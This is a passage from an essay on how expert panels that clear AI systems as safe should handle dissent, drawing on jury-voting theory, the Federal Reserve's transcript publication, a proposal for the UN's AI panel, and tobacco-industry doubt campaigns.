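### Two thirds of the states

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to keep dissent visible without letting anyone block a report. Writing before the UN had settled on its panel, they proposed an expert committee of fifteen to twenty people and a council of forty member states. The experts would write the annual report by consensus, with a norm of including "all credible positions on an issue". The council would then review it, and any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take two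 thirds of the council, or 27 states. Fourteen states could therefore keep a sentence that the others wanted to change, whereas under the IPCC's line-by-line approval a few governments can delay one.

The UN did not create such a council, and its panel's findings need no government's approval. The proposal shows that a majority vote can be safer for scientists than consensus when the voters are governments. But its footnotes would list only the states that objected, perhaps for political reasons, and not the scientists who disagreed. Those scientists would have to rely on the norm of including credible positions, and the experts in the majority would decide which positions were credible.

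### When everyone must agree

Requiring every member to agree before a panel clears a system may be less safe than a government expects. In a 1998 paper on juries, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that such a rule can lead members to hide their doubts even if they vote in secret and fear nobody.

Suppose a panel of three votes without discussion on whether a system is safe, and a single "unsafe" vote is enough to refuse it. The system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each member has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. One member, an engineer, has evidence that points to "unsafe". Her vote matters only if both colleagues vote "safe", so she should vote as if they had. If their votes reflect their evidence, two pieces of evidence favour "safe" and hers is against. Hers cancels one of them, and the other leaves odds of 7 to 3 that the system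 is safe. If she is willing to clear any system that is more likely safe than not, she votes "safe". In effect, she reasons that if both colleagues are satisfied, she is probably wrong.

Her colleagues can reason the same way. But if doubters always voted "safe", the votes would contain no information, and she would do better to follow her own evidence. In the model's equilibrium, a doubter has no reason to prefer either vote. On a panel of three, doubters then vote "safe" 31% of the time, and the panel clears 14% of unsafe systems, compared with 3% if everyone voted as their evidence suggested.

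On a larger panel, the engineer has to imagine more colleagues who are all satisfied, so the pull toward voting "safe" is stronger. With twelve members, doubters vote "safe" 82% of the time.

| Rule for a panel of twelve | Clears a safe system | Clears an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| All must agree, and everyone votes on their own evidence | 1% | Almost never |
| All must agree, and doubters reason like the engineer | 52% | 21% |
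| Seven votes are enough | 88% | 4% |

The strictest rule lets through about five times as many unsafe systems as a bare majority does, and blocks four times as many safe ones.

This result depends on how sure members want to be. If the engineer would clear a system only when she was 90% confident, odds of 7 to 3 would not be enough, so she would vote "unsafe" on a panel of three. The pull toward voting "safe" returns on panels of five or more. A panel of twelve that shares this standard and requires unanimity clears 0.5% of unsafe systems but only 14% of safe ones. A rule of eight votes out of twelve would clear 72% of the safe systems and stop 99% of the unsafe ones. A sponsor who wants caution therefore gains more by agreeing on a standard of proof than by requiring unanimity.

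Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Participants voted in groups of three or six, and each person's evidence was right 70% of the time. When conviction required unanimity and nobody could talk, between 30% and 50% of the people whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict. However, the groups of six convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model. People in larger groups may vote against their own evidence less often than the theory predicts.

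### If members talk first

Real panels talk before they vote, and in 2000 Peter Coughlan argued that this removes most of the problem. Suppose the three members first take a non-binding straw vote. If they all want the same thing, none of them gains by misreporting her evidence, because doing so would only make the group's decision worse. The straw vote therefore shows everyone all three pieces of evidence. If two point to "safe" and one to "unsafe", the engineer can vote "safe" in the final ballot, in line with the pooled evidence, without having hidden her own.

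The record still omits the dissenting member's view. The minister reads that the panel was unanimous and may conclude that all three members found the system safe, a result about 13 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. But the panel is unanimous whenever at least two of the three pieces of evidence favour "safe", which is only 3.6 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Coughlan's straw vote protects the panel's decision, and publishing its result would also keep readers from overestimating the evidence.

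A unanimity rule also works only if members want roughly the same thing. Suppose one member would clear a system at 60% confidence and another only at 99%. Under unanimity, the stricter member has a veto. The more lenient member then has a reason not to mention a slightly worrying finding, because the stricter one would use it to block a system that the lenient one would still clear. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed in 2006 that when members are unsure of each other's leanings, unanimity makes full honesty in discussion harder to sustain than other voting rules do. An AI panel that includes people worried about catastrophe and people worried about delay is in this position. The earlier advice to choose members who disagree therefore fits badly with a unanimity rule.

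### When members learn that someone is recording

A panel could counter rules that hide disagreement by publishing everything its members say. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee shows what may happen. Its staff had long recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, and members generally believed that the tapes were then erased. In 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that transcripts going back to 1976 still existed. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them, and to publish transcripts of new meetings after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought the tapes were erased with what they said once they knew transcripts would be published.

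Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members of the Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to speak against the interest rate that Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. In an earlier study of transcripts from the Greenspan years, Meade found that members disagreed with his proposals aloud about 30% of the time, while only 7.5% of the formal votes were dissents.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat published a broader analysis in 2018. They used software to sort everything members said into topics, then compared newer members with veterans, expecting newcomers to react more to publicity because they have more of a reputation to build. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newcomers came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to what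 others were saying. Newcomers' influence, measured by whether colleagues later took up their topics, rose after 1993, and the researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

More influence does not mean better decisions, and this evidence comes from one committee in one period. The American economy was also fairly calm in the mid-1990s, which may have left members less to argue about. Comparing newcomers with veterans helps account for this, since both groups faced the same economy, but the calm is more likely to have affected Meade and Stasavage's result.

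Publicity might likewise lead members of an AI panel to study the file more thoroughly but be more careful about disagreeing over the verdict. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish records of its deliberations, which may make its meetings more orderly but less candid. A minority statement inhibits candour less than a transcript, because its author decides what goes into it and publishes only after thinking the matter through. A transcript also exposes half-formed worries that a member would like to try out on her colleagues, such as the engineer's first remark about her laboratory. Delaying publication may not solve this, since even a five-year delay did not reassure the committee's members. Publishing written reasons and vote counts, but not who said what in the room, would preserve most of the improvement in preparation.

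### Doubt for hire

Any right to dissent is open to abuse. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades paying for research that made the harm of smoking look uncertain. An AI developer, or a campaign group opposing it, could hope that a friendly panel member would use dissent to create similar doubt.

A unanimity rule gives an obstructive member the most power. Suppose 2% of experts would never accept a particular finding, whether from conviction or for money. A panel of ten would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of forty a 55% chance. This is a good reason for the UN panel not to require unanimity. Where members can only add a statement, an obstructive member can embarrass the panel but cannot block its findings.

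The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent damages science. Climate researchers have had to spend time answering objections made in bad faith, and hostile attacks have led some to soften their claims or avoid certain subjects. They proposed that dissent is harmful when four conditions hold together. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it accepts risks to the public in order to reduce risks to producers, and the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

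A paid objection that a system's dangers are exaggerated could meet all four conditions. The engineer's objection would not, because if she is wrong, the consequences fall on the developer and its customers rather than on people exposed to a dangerous system. But her objection comes close to failing on standards, since it relies on six runs that nobody has repeated. The standards condition is hard to apply to AI in any case, because the field has few established standards for showing that a system is safe.

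Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this approach in a series of papers and in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). Anyone who applies such criteria has to decide what the proper standards are and which risks matter most, and those are often the points in dispute. On a panel, the majority would make that decision about the people who disagree with it. A member with a bad motive may also have a sound argument. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that honest scientists may keep quiet if they fear that colleagues will class them with the tobacco industry. They also argue that the public often rejects expert advice because it distrusts the institutions or has different values, and that removing dissenters would not change this.

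Their objection is strongest where the majority would judge motives or credibility, as it would under the Oxford proposal's norm. It is weaker against rules about form that apply to everyone. A panel could limit each minority statement to a few pages, set a deadline that no statement can extend, and require the author to disclose financial ties, cite evidence that others can check and describe a result that would change her mind. A secretary can check these things without deciding who is right. The engineer could meet every requirement. A hired sceptic might too, but he would have to commit to a test he could fail.

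The majority should then publish a reply beside each minority statement. If the security specialist had filed a statement about the gap in the log, the minister could have read in the reply that a faulty clock caused it. She would also have seen from the reply to the engineer's statement that nobody had explained the four runs.
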